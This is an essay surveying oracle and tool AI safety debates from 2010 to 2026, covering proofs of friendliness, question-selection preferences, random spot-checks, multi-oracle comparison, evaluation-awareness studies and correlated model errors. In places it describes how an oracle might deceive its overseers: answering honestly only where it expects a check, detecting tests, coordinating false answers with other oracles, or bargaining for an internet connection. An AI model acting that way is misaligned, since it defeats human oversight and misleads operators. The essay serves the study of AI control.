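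Karnofsky thought Wei Dai had understated the risk. Even if the Singularity Institute had a formal argument that its AI would be friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he would put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He worried that the formal statement might fail to express the programmers' values, or that it might express them accurately but the values themselves might be disastrous. The AI could also have a faulty picture of the world, which might not show until the AI had already changed a great deal.

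His figure is a guess about a plan in which people release the AI without any trials. Much of his pessimism came from the lack of trials, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can learn from mistakes along the way. People using an oracle could go more slowly, and a mistaken proof about a sorting program would do little harm. The worry is much more serious when they ask for a proof that an AI is friendly, because they may discover a mistake only by running the AI.

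### Nobody had a statement to prove

Everyone knows what a sorted list is, so a careful person can write the full requirement in a few minutes. Defining security is harder, but cryptographers can publish a definition and wait for somebody to find an attack that it overlooks. In 2010 researchers had no comparable definition of friendliness, let alone one that had survived years of criticism, so they could not have told an AI what to prove even if it had been willing to prove anything they asked.

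Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, acknowledged in *So You Want to Save the World* that many of the problems it described had not yet been stated with mathematical precision, and that finding a precise statement was part of each problem. He was hopeful because mathematicians had precisely defined other vague ideas, as Kolmogorov did with complexity. MIRI was less hopeful in 2013. It thought specifying friendliness looked much harder than specifying security because it involves a good deal of philosophy, which humans are "notoriously bad" at. MIRI still regarded proofs as necessary for Friendly AI, but its staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly".

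Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much a proof from a hostile AI could help. In a comment on *Cryptographic Boxes*, Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify the friendliness of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence without also being able to build a friendly one themselves. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the goals of well-meaning builders while an AI rewrote its own code, and would not work on a finished AI from an enemy. Another commenter compared this to designing spacesuits for horses, because by the time people knew how to reach the moon, they also knew how to build electric rovers.

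A third commenter tried to list the assumptions of Christiano's plan, including that verifying a proof of friendliness is easier than producing one. Yudkowsky answered that this was false. When pressed, he said he had tried to write an explanation but had given up because it was too long. If he meant only checking a formal proof, he was almost certainly wrong, since a computer can do that quickly. His claim is much more plausible if he meant the whole job, including defining friendliness and finding a way to prove things about it. Read that way, it resembles his 2008 argument that an oracle able to supply the code would already be FAI-complete.

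Christiano thought Yudkowsky underestimated how useful it would be to have a superintelligence write the proof, because people would then only need a formal language in which they could describe friendliness. But he conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem, because even stating what friendliness means is "incredibly difficult". Another commenter, who saw no evidence that provably friendly AI was possible even in principle, also said the problem was "choosing the axioms" rather than proving the theorems.

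Christiano pointed out a partial way round this, since any theory of friendliness ought to let people check at least some programs. On Yudkowsky's approach, for example, an AI might show that it had derived a new program from one already known to be friendly, using only changes that preserve friendliness. A computer could check each change. But somebody would have to supply the first friendly program and a proof that it was friendly.

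A more modest suggestion was to ask the AI for help only with parts of the problem that already had a secure method of proof. People would still decide what friendliness means and how the parts fit together. This seems the most workable version of Christiano's idea, although one sceptic doubted that there would be many such parts.

### What readers said about answers without a proof

Several LessWrong readers recognised that the answers people most wanted would be the ones they could not check. In the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes*, one reader proposed asking the AI for a textbook on friendliness, with exercises, so that a team could learn the theory and build a friendly AI with full understanding. The same reader remarked sarcastically that human beings are difficult to fool. Someone else asked whether anyone would notice if the theory had a hole and the AI had glossed over it with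 "the best hand-waving ever written". The textbook's defender was not at all confident that anyone would, and added that they wouldn't trust such a textbook even from human experts with good motives.

Accepting only answers that a program can check rules out every question that people can't yet state formally, including what friendliness is. Without that requirement, people would again have to trust answers they can't check. A commenter on *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* agreed that an oracle might help people create a friendly AI, but would "under no circumstances" call the oracle safe unless it was already friendly.

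The requirement came up again when Armstrong (2012), in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, invited suggestions on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where he worked. A commenter called Manfred thought it would be important to ask how to build a friendly AI, if people could trust the oracle's answer. Another, billswift, wrote that people need to be able to check an answer even when they need the AI to produce it. Neither explained how people could check an answer to Manfred's question. A reply to Manfred recommended asking for a proof of friendliness in two versions, one in English and one that a computer could check. That would guard against faulty reasoning, but people would still have to compare the two versions and decide whether the formal one meant what they wanted.

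Wei Dai thought it was a bad question, because a question that is safe for one oracle could be dangerous for another. The risk also depended on the machine's design and goals, what it already knew, how people contained it, and what they did with the answer.

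## 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on which questions to ask

About four months after Armstrong asked LessWrong readers for safe questions, he, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box* in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. They divided questions for an oracle into predictions and problems, and recommended favouring answers that people can check independently, solutions they can reverse, and solutions they can understand. Unlike Christiano's filter, which excluded every question that people could not state formally, these preferences allow questions about machines, medicines and taxes. However, people have to judge how well each question meets them.

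### Predictions and problems

A prediction describes what will happen, often if people do something first. One of the paper's examples is the ten-year effects of a 1% rise in income tax. A problem is a request for a way to get some result, such as a cure for cancer.

The difference affects how much the oracle chooses. A government that asks about a tax rise has already picked the policy, and can drop it if the forecast looks bad. When doctors ask for a cancer cure, the oracle picks the treatment, and they see only the one it prints. The doctors could instead propose treatments and ask the oracle to predict what each would do. They would then make the choice, but the oracle could only help them find the best treatment they had already thought of.

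Predictions can also affect what they predict. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this performativity and notes that it can create self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose an oracle publicly predicts that a shaky bank will fail by Friday. Depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the oracle had predicted that the bank would survive, they might have left their money in, and the bank would have survived. Either prediction would turn out to be right, so an oracle that aims only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open. Keeping the prediction secret would prevent the run, but governments usually want forecasts so that they can act on them.

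### What each preference guards against

An independent check mainly guards against false answers. It must not rely on the oracle's explanation of why its answer is right, because an oracle that got the answer wrong could also get the explanation wrong.

Reversibility protects against correct answers that have bad effects nobody foresaw. If people can undo a change, they don't need to predict all its effects, but they still have to notice the harm in time.

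Understanding a solution helps people notice when it solves the wrong problem or does something extra that they didn't test for. But people can wrongly think they understand it. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had warned that people who reason informally tend to picture one course of events in which nothing exceptional happens. He thought this worked much better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than their own. A clear explanation from an oracle could encourage the same mistake.

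None of the preferences does much to protect against an oracle that bargains with its operators. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) quotes a warning from Armstrong and his co-authors that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". For example, an oracle might offer to cure an operator's sick child in return for an internet connection. The offer could be sincere, and checking that the cure works would only make it more tempting.

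### A better bulldozer and a new world economy

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted asking for a better bulldozer with asking for a new way to organise the world economy. They thought people might be able to check the bulldozer design. Engineers know what a bulldozer is for, so they can build the new one and compare how much earth it moves and how much fuel it burns with an existing model. If they dislike the result, they can scrap it. They can probably also understand how it works, since most of its parts will be familiar, such as tracks, hydraulics and an engine.

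The design could still be hard to check if it relied on an unfamiliar alloy or on ten million lines of control software. The engineers could then ask for a design that uses only known materials and no computer. The bulldozer would probably be worse, but they would understand much better what they were building.

A new world economy does badly on all three preferences. It would be even harder to test than a plan for one country, because once every country had adopted it, economists would have no other economy to compare it with. Repealing laws would not be enough to reverse it. If the plan had abolished stock exchanges, people would have to rebuild them, find traders and persuade investors to come back. Anyone who had grown rich under the new system would have a reason to resist.

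People might understand each rule of the new system without understanding what all the rules would do together. A plan with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs of rules that might affect each other, not counting larger combinations. A bulldozer also has many parts, but engineers can find out how the parts work together by driving it.

### Where the preferences conflict

The paper's other examples fall between these two. The table applies the three preferences to all five.

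| Question | Can people check the answer? | Can they reverse it? | Can they understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better bulldozer | Mostly, by building and driving one | Yes, by scrapping it | Probably |
| A new way of organising the world economy | Hardly at all beforehand | Only with great difficulty | Perhaps each rule, but not the whole |
| A cure for cancer | Partly, in trials | They can stop using it, but may not be able to undo harm | Perhaps not |
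| A new memory substrate for hard drives | Its ordinary performance, yes | They can replace the drives, but need copies of the data | Only if they understand the physics |
| The effects over ten years of a 1% rise in income tax | Partly, if the rise happens and they wait | They can repeal the tax, but not its effects so far | Yes, if the answer is simple enough |

With the cancer cure, the preferences for checking and understanding can conflict. Doctors already use some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that the drugs help. If doctors insisted on understanding an oracle's cure, they might reject one that would save many lives. But trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the usual 95% confidence limit), or 10,000 of the next ten million patients. Knowing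 how the drug works might help doctors predict the reaction.

A memory substrate is the material in which a drive stores data. Engineers can easily test a new one by writing data to it and reading the data back. They would find it much harder to rule out that the material stores everything correctly except for one particular sequence of 64 bits, which it changes. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such sequences, so a machine that tested a billion every second would take about 585 years to try them all. A physicist who understood the material might be able to show at once, without trying every sequence, that it could not recognise one.

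*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that even an oracle limited to one subject could use hard-to-verify answers to carry out intricate plans without the user's knowledge. So restricting an oracle to materials science would not by itself make the memory substrate safe.

An answer can also be easy to check but impossible to take back. People can confirm a short mathematical proof in an afternoon, but if it shows how to break a common form of encryption, they cannot make its readers forget it. The three preferences include no rule for weighing one against another, so people would have to decide case by case which mattered most.

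### Why accuracy is hard to define

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called accuracy an AI-complete problem, like translating a novel well. They argued that a useful answer has to simplify, and that no formal rule identifies which simplifications mislead. A complete answer to the tax question for the United States would cover what more than 300 million people earn, buy and do over ten years. Nobody could read it, so the oracle has to leave nearly everything out.

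Economists face the same difficulty. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising all tax rates on ordinary income by one percentage point would reduce the deficit by $1,081.3 billion from 2023 to 2032. Its later estimate for 2025 to 2034, which Fox Business reported in *The federal deficit keeps growing and the Congressional Budget Office has solutions*, was $1,185 billion. Both estimates concern the government's budget, but a voter might care more about jobs or wages.

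Even estimates of the effect on the budget depend heavily on what economists count. In *Raise Individual Income Tax Rates by 10 Percent Across the Board*, the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, modelled a larger increase that would raise the top rate from 37% to 40.7%. It estimated that this would reduce the deficit over ten years, before interest payments, by $3,158 billion if the size of the economy did not change, but by only $1,888 billion after allowing for the effect on the economy. An oracle that gave only the larger figure, correctly labelled, would not be lying, but a reader who missed the label would expect about two-thirds more money than the government was likely to get on the second estimate.

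"A 1% rise" is also ambiguous, because it could take a 37% rate to 38% or only to 37.37%. One-tenth of the Tax Foundation's larger figure is about $316 billion, less than a third of CBO's estimate for a one-point rise. The two organisations used different models, so the comparison is rough, but most of the difference comes from the meaning of "1%".

A formal rule for what the oracle may leave out would be hard to write. Suppose it could omit any effect smaller than 1% of the total. In CBO's example, it could then omit a $10 billion loss, even if the whole loss fell on a few thousand families. Lowering the limit to $1 million would catch that loss, but there could be more than a million effects of that size to list. A human adviser avoids this problem by knowing what the finance minister cares about and what she has probably overlooked.

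A superintelligent oracle might easily learn what would mislead its readers. Its builders would still have to make it use that knowledge to inform readers, and they have no formula for doing so. Yudkowsky claims that an oracle able to write safe AI code must be FAI-complete. Informing readers without misleading them is a smaller demand, because an oracle can avoid misleading people about taxes without knowing how to run the world for them.

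People can reduce the problem by asking narrower questions. If they ask how much income tax the US Treasury will collect in 2030, the answer is a single number that they can check against the figure the Treasury later publishes. But an oracle that answers only narrow questions cannot warn a government about an effect that nobody thought to ask about.

Conditions that look precise can also need interpretation. When Armstrong asked for safe questions, a commenter suggested telling the oracle to use no more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy in total. Armstrong answered that it could reorganise much of the world with that amount, or create another entity to do the work and bring back the answer. The commenter thought the word "total" ruled this out. Armstrong disagreed, because even tiny actions eventually have large effects and no clear boundary separates these from deliberate manipulation.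 Yudkowsky had doubted "no side effects" in 2008 for much the same reason. Another commenter concluded that no question to a powerful oracle was safe until people had verified how it interpreted grammar.

### The hope for a checkable friendly AI

The preferences favour fairly modest questions, which may not be the ones that matter most. A reader called FAWS asked Armstrong why anyone should care about questions whose answers would save only a few million lives. FAWS argued that if somebody else was likely to build an unfriendly AI eventually, having one safe oracle would not be enough to save the world, so the important questions were how to stop an unfriendly AI and how to build a friendly one.

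In 2005, Bostrom argued that it might be easier to persuade people to ask an oracle a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that would transform the world. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that an oracle might produce "a simple, checkable version of friendly AI".

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists what such a check would need. A safety specification describes the property people want the AI to have. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier establishes that the AI satisfies the specification within that model.

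The verifier is probably the easiest part, because a simple proof checker would do. The specification is much harder, and *Provably safe systems* accepts that people do not yet know how to specify "Don't harm humans" formally. It argues that proofs about easier properties, such as those in cybersecurity, could still greatly improve safety, but they would not show that an AI was friendly.

The world model would also have to be very broad. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires it to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, overestimating effects where feasible. For a machine that only controls the pressure in a boiler, engineers may need little more than the physics of steam. For a friendly AI, the relevant effects include anything that could seriously harm people, whether through physics, politics or family life. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research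 Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as an area of research, and says they "remain challenging to construct".

An oracle could propose the specification and the world model as well as the proof. People would have to decide whether to accept them, which is presumably why Armstrong and his co-authors wanted a simple version. Philosophers and engineers could argue about every line of a one-page specification and test it on difficult cases, but with a million pages they would have to rely on summaries, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

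A simple program can still be hard to predict. Take a whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, then repeat. Starting from 27, the number climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The program takes only a few lines, but mathematicians tried for decades without proving that every starting number reaches 1. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that even code people have written can surprise them. So being able to read a friendly AI's code would not be enough to verify it. The oracle would also have to choose a design whose behaviour people could prove things about.

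*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims a more general limit, that above some level of complexity no fixed formal system can certify every behaviour that follows the rules. Complexity here is roughly the length of the shortest complete description of something. The limit can't hold for every rule, because a short program can confirm that a list of numbers is in ascending order even if the list is enormous and has no shorter description. The paper also allows that a complicated behaviour could come with its own proof. Complexity alone therefore does not make an answer uncheckable, although it makes the answer much harder for a person to understand.

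The hope also requires people to recognise a good definition of friendliness that they could not have written. This sometimes happens in mathematics. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had a precise definition of a continuous curve, which students can now learn in a week. But the definition allowed curves so jagged that they have no slope at any point, which surprised many who had accepted it. A similar surprise about friendliness could be a disaster if people had already built the AI.

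People could avoid some of this work if they trusted the oracle to share their goals. But Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought a friendly oracle was hardly easier to design than a friendly AI. Anyone who needs help with friendliness is therefore likely to have an oracle they can't trust, and must check its answers. What the three authors hoped for could still happen, but only if friendliness has a definition short enough for people to examine and people can tell it from a slightly wrong one supplied by a machine much cleverer than they are.

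### How much safer an oracle would be

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found the methods of controlling an oracle discouraging, but still concluded that oracles were probably safer than unrestricted AI. In their abstract, they wrote more cautiously that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". In the abstract of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", but warned that people could fall into traps or simply become dependent on oracles.

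It is hard to dispute that a machine is "strictly safer" in a box than out of one, because without robots or an internet connection it has fewer ways to do harm. The claim is less certain for a whole project, because people who believe a box will protect them may build the machine sooner or follow its advice more readily. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* cites the 2012 paper for the view that isolation offers little guarantee if the AI's goals conflict with those of its users. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also suggested asking an oracle test questions and comparing the answers of several oracles, which might reveal some false answers that people could not check directly.

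## 2012: Random checks and comparison of several oracles

*Thinking inside the box* also describes two ways to gain trust in answers that nobody has checked. People could check a random sample of an oracle's answers and draw conclusions about the rest, or they could ask several different oracles the same question and compare the answers. Auditors similarly inspect a sample of a company's invoices, and patients ask a second doctor about a serious diagnosis.

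### Checking a random sample

In the first method, the operators ask only questions that people could in principle answer themselves. After the oracle answers, they pick some of the questions at random and work out the answers independently. If even one of the oracle's answers to these is false, they reject the whole batch.

If a fraction p of the answers is false, n random checks will find no false answers with probability (1 − p)^n. When 1% of the answers are false, 100 checks will find none of them about 37% of the time, but 1,000 checks will find none only about once in 23,000 times. When 0.3% are false, 1,000 checks will find none about 5% of the time. So if 1,000 checks find no false answers, a rate above about 0.3% is unlikely at the usual 95% confidence level.

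That may be good enough when each false answer does little harm. At a rate of 0.3%, a million answers would include 3,000 false ones. A railway might tolerate that if it had asked for the dimensions of spare parts and could send back those that didn't fit. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the operators would need about three million clean checks, more than the number of answers they have.

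The method is much weaker against a single disastrous falsehood. If one answer in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe and the operators check 1,000 at random, they have a 10% chance of checking that answer. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to check 9,500. Frequent lying is easier to catch. If ten answers are false, 1,000 checks will miss all of them about 35% of the time, which falls to about 4% if thirty are false.

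Rejecting the whole batch might discourage an oracle from lying if it wants people to use its answers. But an oracle that needs only one lie to succeed might accept a 10% risk of losing everything else if it valued the lie enough.

The arithmetic also assumes that the checkers never make mistakes. If they wrongly reject one correct answer in 1,000, an honest oracle has about a 63% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 checks. The operators could re-examine each rejected answer before throwing everything away. Missed errors are harder to correct because nobody has a reason to re-examine an answer that passed. If the checkers notice only half of the false answers they examine, 1,000 clean checks rule out an error rate above about 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If the oracle can write a kind of falsehood that the checkers never notice, no number of checks will reveal it.

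### What the sample leaves out

Random checking saves work on questions that people could already answer. If each check takes an engineer a month, checking 1,000 answers instead of 10,000 saves 750 years of labour. But random checking does not help people check an answer that is too difficult for them, because the calculation applies only to answers that could have been in the sample.

Suppose operators ask 9,900 questions about engineering and 100 about how to organise an economy, and they can check only the engineering answers. If they checked 1,000 of those and found no errors, that would suggest that few of the engineering answers are false. They would get the same result even if all 100 answers about the economy were false.

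People might still trust the economic answers because of the oracle's record in engineering. That assumes the oracle is as able and as honest in economics as in engineering. It might be honest but worse at economics, or it might answer truthfully wherever it expected a check and lie elsewhere.

The same assumption matters within the engineering questions. If the oracle can tell which answers people will check, it can answer those truthfully and lie in the rest, so even 1,000 clean checks would be no evidence that the unchecked answers are true. Partial knowledge would also help it. Suppose people check 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and the oracle can identify a group of 5,000 that will receive only 50 of those checks. A lie in that group has a 1% chance of discovery instead of 10%.

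### Whether language models can recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether somebody needed the result or was measuring performance, and scored the record by how many replies pointed to an evaluation.

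Given a random evaluation and a random real record, a model that is guessing will score the evaluation higher half the time (counting ties as half). The 12 models did so between 76% and 89% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did better than the older ones.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly, rather than what they do unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, but had to assume that the models answered honestly. The records of real use came from public sources and may not reflect what companies' customers normally ask. Which model produced a record of real use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, so the figures partly reflect differences in style.

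Some models raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of certain test runs. They also cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

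This is a serious problem for questions written specially to test an oracle. It is less serious for random checking as the 2012 paper proposed it, because there the operators have a real use for every question and choose only afterwards which answers to check. The questions therefore cannot reveal which answers will be checked, provided the oracle cannot predict or influence the choice. But an oracle might still recognise questions whose answers people could never check, and random selection does not hide those. One of the 20 questions that Li and colleagues tried on their models was whether the person making a request already seemed to know what a good response would look like.

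### Why several oracles might agree on the truth

The second method might work even when nobody can check any of the answers. It relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out. Suppose two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they pick the same one. Random choices would match once in 100 attempts, but people do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point or focal point.

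Suppose that several isolated oracles each want their answer to match the others', perhaps because people will discard answers that disagree. An oracle that lies has to guess which of possibly thousands of lies the others will tell. There is only one truth, and all the oracles know it, so it is an obvious Schelling point. Agreement is then evidence that they told the truth.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom themselves objected that the answer most pleasing to the listeners is also a Schelling point. If a finance minister asks whether her reform will work, each oracle can guess that she hopes to hear "yes" and that the others have noticed too. Yes-or-no questions make matters worse because there is only one possible lie, so all the liars will agree on it.

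If the oracles have similar goals, the answer that best serves those goals could be another Schelling point. Yudkowsky raised a similar possibility in 2010, when he told Christiano that copies of an AI might cooperate by predicting one another. Using different designs makes this less likely only if the designs lead to different goals.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can find Schelling points. They put each of 28 questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham to more than 20 models 90 times, shuffling the possible answers. Some instructions told the model to coordinate with an unseen partner, and others only told it to pick an answer.

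The models often agreed as well as people, or better. Their advantage was largest when they were only told to pick, so shared habits, rather than any attempt to coordinate, produced much of the agreement. They did worse than people on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Asking them for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised them to the human level or above, but more reasoning did not help.

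The questions had no true answer, so something other than truth must have led the models to agree. This supports the 2012 objection. The improvement from the cultural instruction is a particular problem for comparing oracles, since it suggests that models can converge on an answer based on what is familiar to people.

### When different models make the same mistake

Even honest oracles may agree on a false answer because they all make the same mistake. Suppose three oracles answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so when they agree, they are wrong once in 730 times.

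Now suppose that the same misconception misleads all three oracles on 5% of questions, and their other errors are independent. Each oracle is still wrong 10% of the time, but when all three agree, they are wrong about one time in 17. The operators could not detect this shared error by measuring each oracle's accuracy separately.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often real models share mistakes. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, because good models naturally agree on many right answers.

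In the set with 71 models, every question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Actual pairs did so 60% of the time. In the larger comparison, where most questions had nine wrong options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, which is a reason to choose oracles from different developers. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

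Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. Their measure compares how often two models agree, c_obs, with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp:

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions with ten options. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure is about 0.47. The measure is 0 for models that agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 for models that always agree. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues grouped models by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors.

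They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and all nine tended to give higher marks to models more like themselves. One judge marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another developer as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small model was right 41% of the time and the larger one 51%. A judge from a different company would therefore not necessarily be impartial.

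Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those answering incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but using its answer would have required knowing which model to believe.

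These studies all use multiple-choice questions, which often include a tempting wrong option. Some of the agreement may come from that option, and people might fall for it too. Kim and colleagues compared the models with random choice, not with people taking the same tests. An oracle answering in its own words would not be shown a tempting wrong option, so its errors might be more varied.

Shared errors also limit what people gain from averaging forecasts, such as estimates of next year's tax revenue. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) argues that a group of models is useful when its members' errors are only weakly correlated, and that a wide range of estimates is not enough. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a standard measure of the loss, the number of independent forecasters who would be equally useful. For n equally accurate forecasters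 whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Fifteen forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are slightly less useful than two independent ones, and adding more can never bring the number above two.

### Comparing answers to open-ended questions

Anyone can see whether several oracles have named the same prime number, but if each produces a four-hundred-page plan for an economy, someone has to judge which differences matter. Two plans might recommend the same taxes for incompatible reasons, or share an aim but differ on a clause that determines whether the banks survive. So even comparing the answers requires some of the expertise that people hoped to do without.

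*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Each model answered each request 50 times. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Two models given the same request for an advertisement produced some of the same phrases.

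But texts can get a high similarity score just by responding to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remained unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues did not settle whether models are unusually alike. If people used such a score to compare oracles, they could easily mistake two different plans for agreement.

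The critics asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The models presumably agree because the comparison is so common in human writing. Oracles could agree on a conventional opinion about economic policy for the same reason, so their agreement would not show that the opinion is correct.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

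Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried to make agreement more informative by changing how they reward it. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, they adapted peer prediction, a method in which nobody needs to know the right answer. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give a particular answer, then revises that estimate after receiving a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

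If the expert's estimate rises from 25% to 50%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If it falls to 12.5%, the score is −0.69. This scoring method partly deals with the worry about pleasing answers. If every oracle would tell the minister "yes" whatever the facts, and the expert knows this, then seeing one "yes" doesn't change its prediction of the next, so the score is zero.

Qiu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by answering dishonestly if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. The simplest version of the proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately for a large and varied enough group.

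A language model that judged deceptive models in the ordinary way did worse than random guessing when they were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Retraining with peer-prediction scores also restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when it was deliberately trained to deceive. The researchers could measure this because they knew the correct answers to their test questions.

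The proof applies to participants that aim for a high score. An oracle with other aims might give up some of its score to get a false answer accepted. Honest answering may also not be the only equilibrium with the highest score. If all the oracles swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew about the swap, their answers would predict one another just as well. Since the method rewards oracles for reporting what they believe, it cannot correct a false belief that they all share.

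## 2012: Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on judging an AI's plans

In May 2012, Karnofsky proposed that people follow the reasoning behind an AI's answers, which random checks and comparisons do not require. He argued that an AI could display its options and predictions as openly as Google Maps displays a route, so that people could judge its plans for themselves. Yudkowsky replied that the reasons for a really good plan might be too long for anyone to read, and that getting an AI to explain them honestly was part of the Friendly AI problem.

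### From Google Maps to tool AI

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier, in a phone call and about a month of emails with Tallinn, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. He argued that once people knew how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers became better at it than people almost overnight, without rewriting their own code. If people came to understand prediction equally well, he thought, they could program a machine to print what would happen if somebody took a given action.

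He then sketched a planning program in a few lines of code, which did roughly this:

1. Work out from the user's request what the user wants.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action, and score how well it fits the request.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky compared the report to the output of Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. A user who disliked the plan could add a condition and run the program again, as a driver can ask for a route that uses a particular road.

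By 2012, Karnofsky was calling this a tool AI, as opposed to an agent. Both use data to calculate which action would best achieve a goal. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could run as a tool by listing its best candidate answers with a score for each. Nothing in such a program rewards it for getting a plan accepted, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. A tool might still misinterpret a question and rank a bad answer first by mistake.

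Karnofsky had agreed with Tallinn that a tool AI would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried most about somebody using it to take over the world. Tallinn worried that people could easily turn it into an agent by writing a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked it for the best action and carried out the answer. In Tallinn's example, the program asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought this would probably work. The main safeguard in a tool AI is therefore the person who reads the plan and decides whether to follow it.

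Tallinn also suspected that the idea combined two different machines. One was a narrow AI, safe only because it was worse than people at something important, such as programming or predicting human behaviour. The other was a full oracle that looked safe because Karnofsky had pictured it working on narrow problems. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought a machine might be able to cure every disease and still be unable to improve its own method of prediction. Evolution had needed millions of years of trial and error to produce the human method.

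### A hundred experts and one tool

Karnofsky put the odds of catastrophe at over 90 per cent for an AI whose safety argument 100 experts had checked. Yet he expected a tool AI to help so much with friendliness that it could make all earlier work on the theory "moot". If 100 experts would miss the flaw in an argument written by other people, it is not obvious why they would find it in one written by a machine that knows far more than they do.

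Karnofsky answered that people could see into a tool's reasoning and carry out "safe experimental testing", trying out a goal before giving it to any agent. Suppose a team writes a goal meant to make people healthy, and the tool's best-scoring plan is to keep everyone permanently sedated in hospital. The team has learned that the goal is wrong without sedating anyone, and it can revise the goal and try again as many times as necessary.

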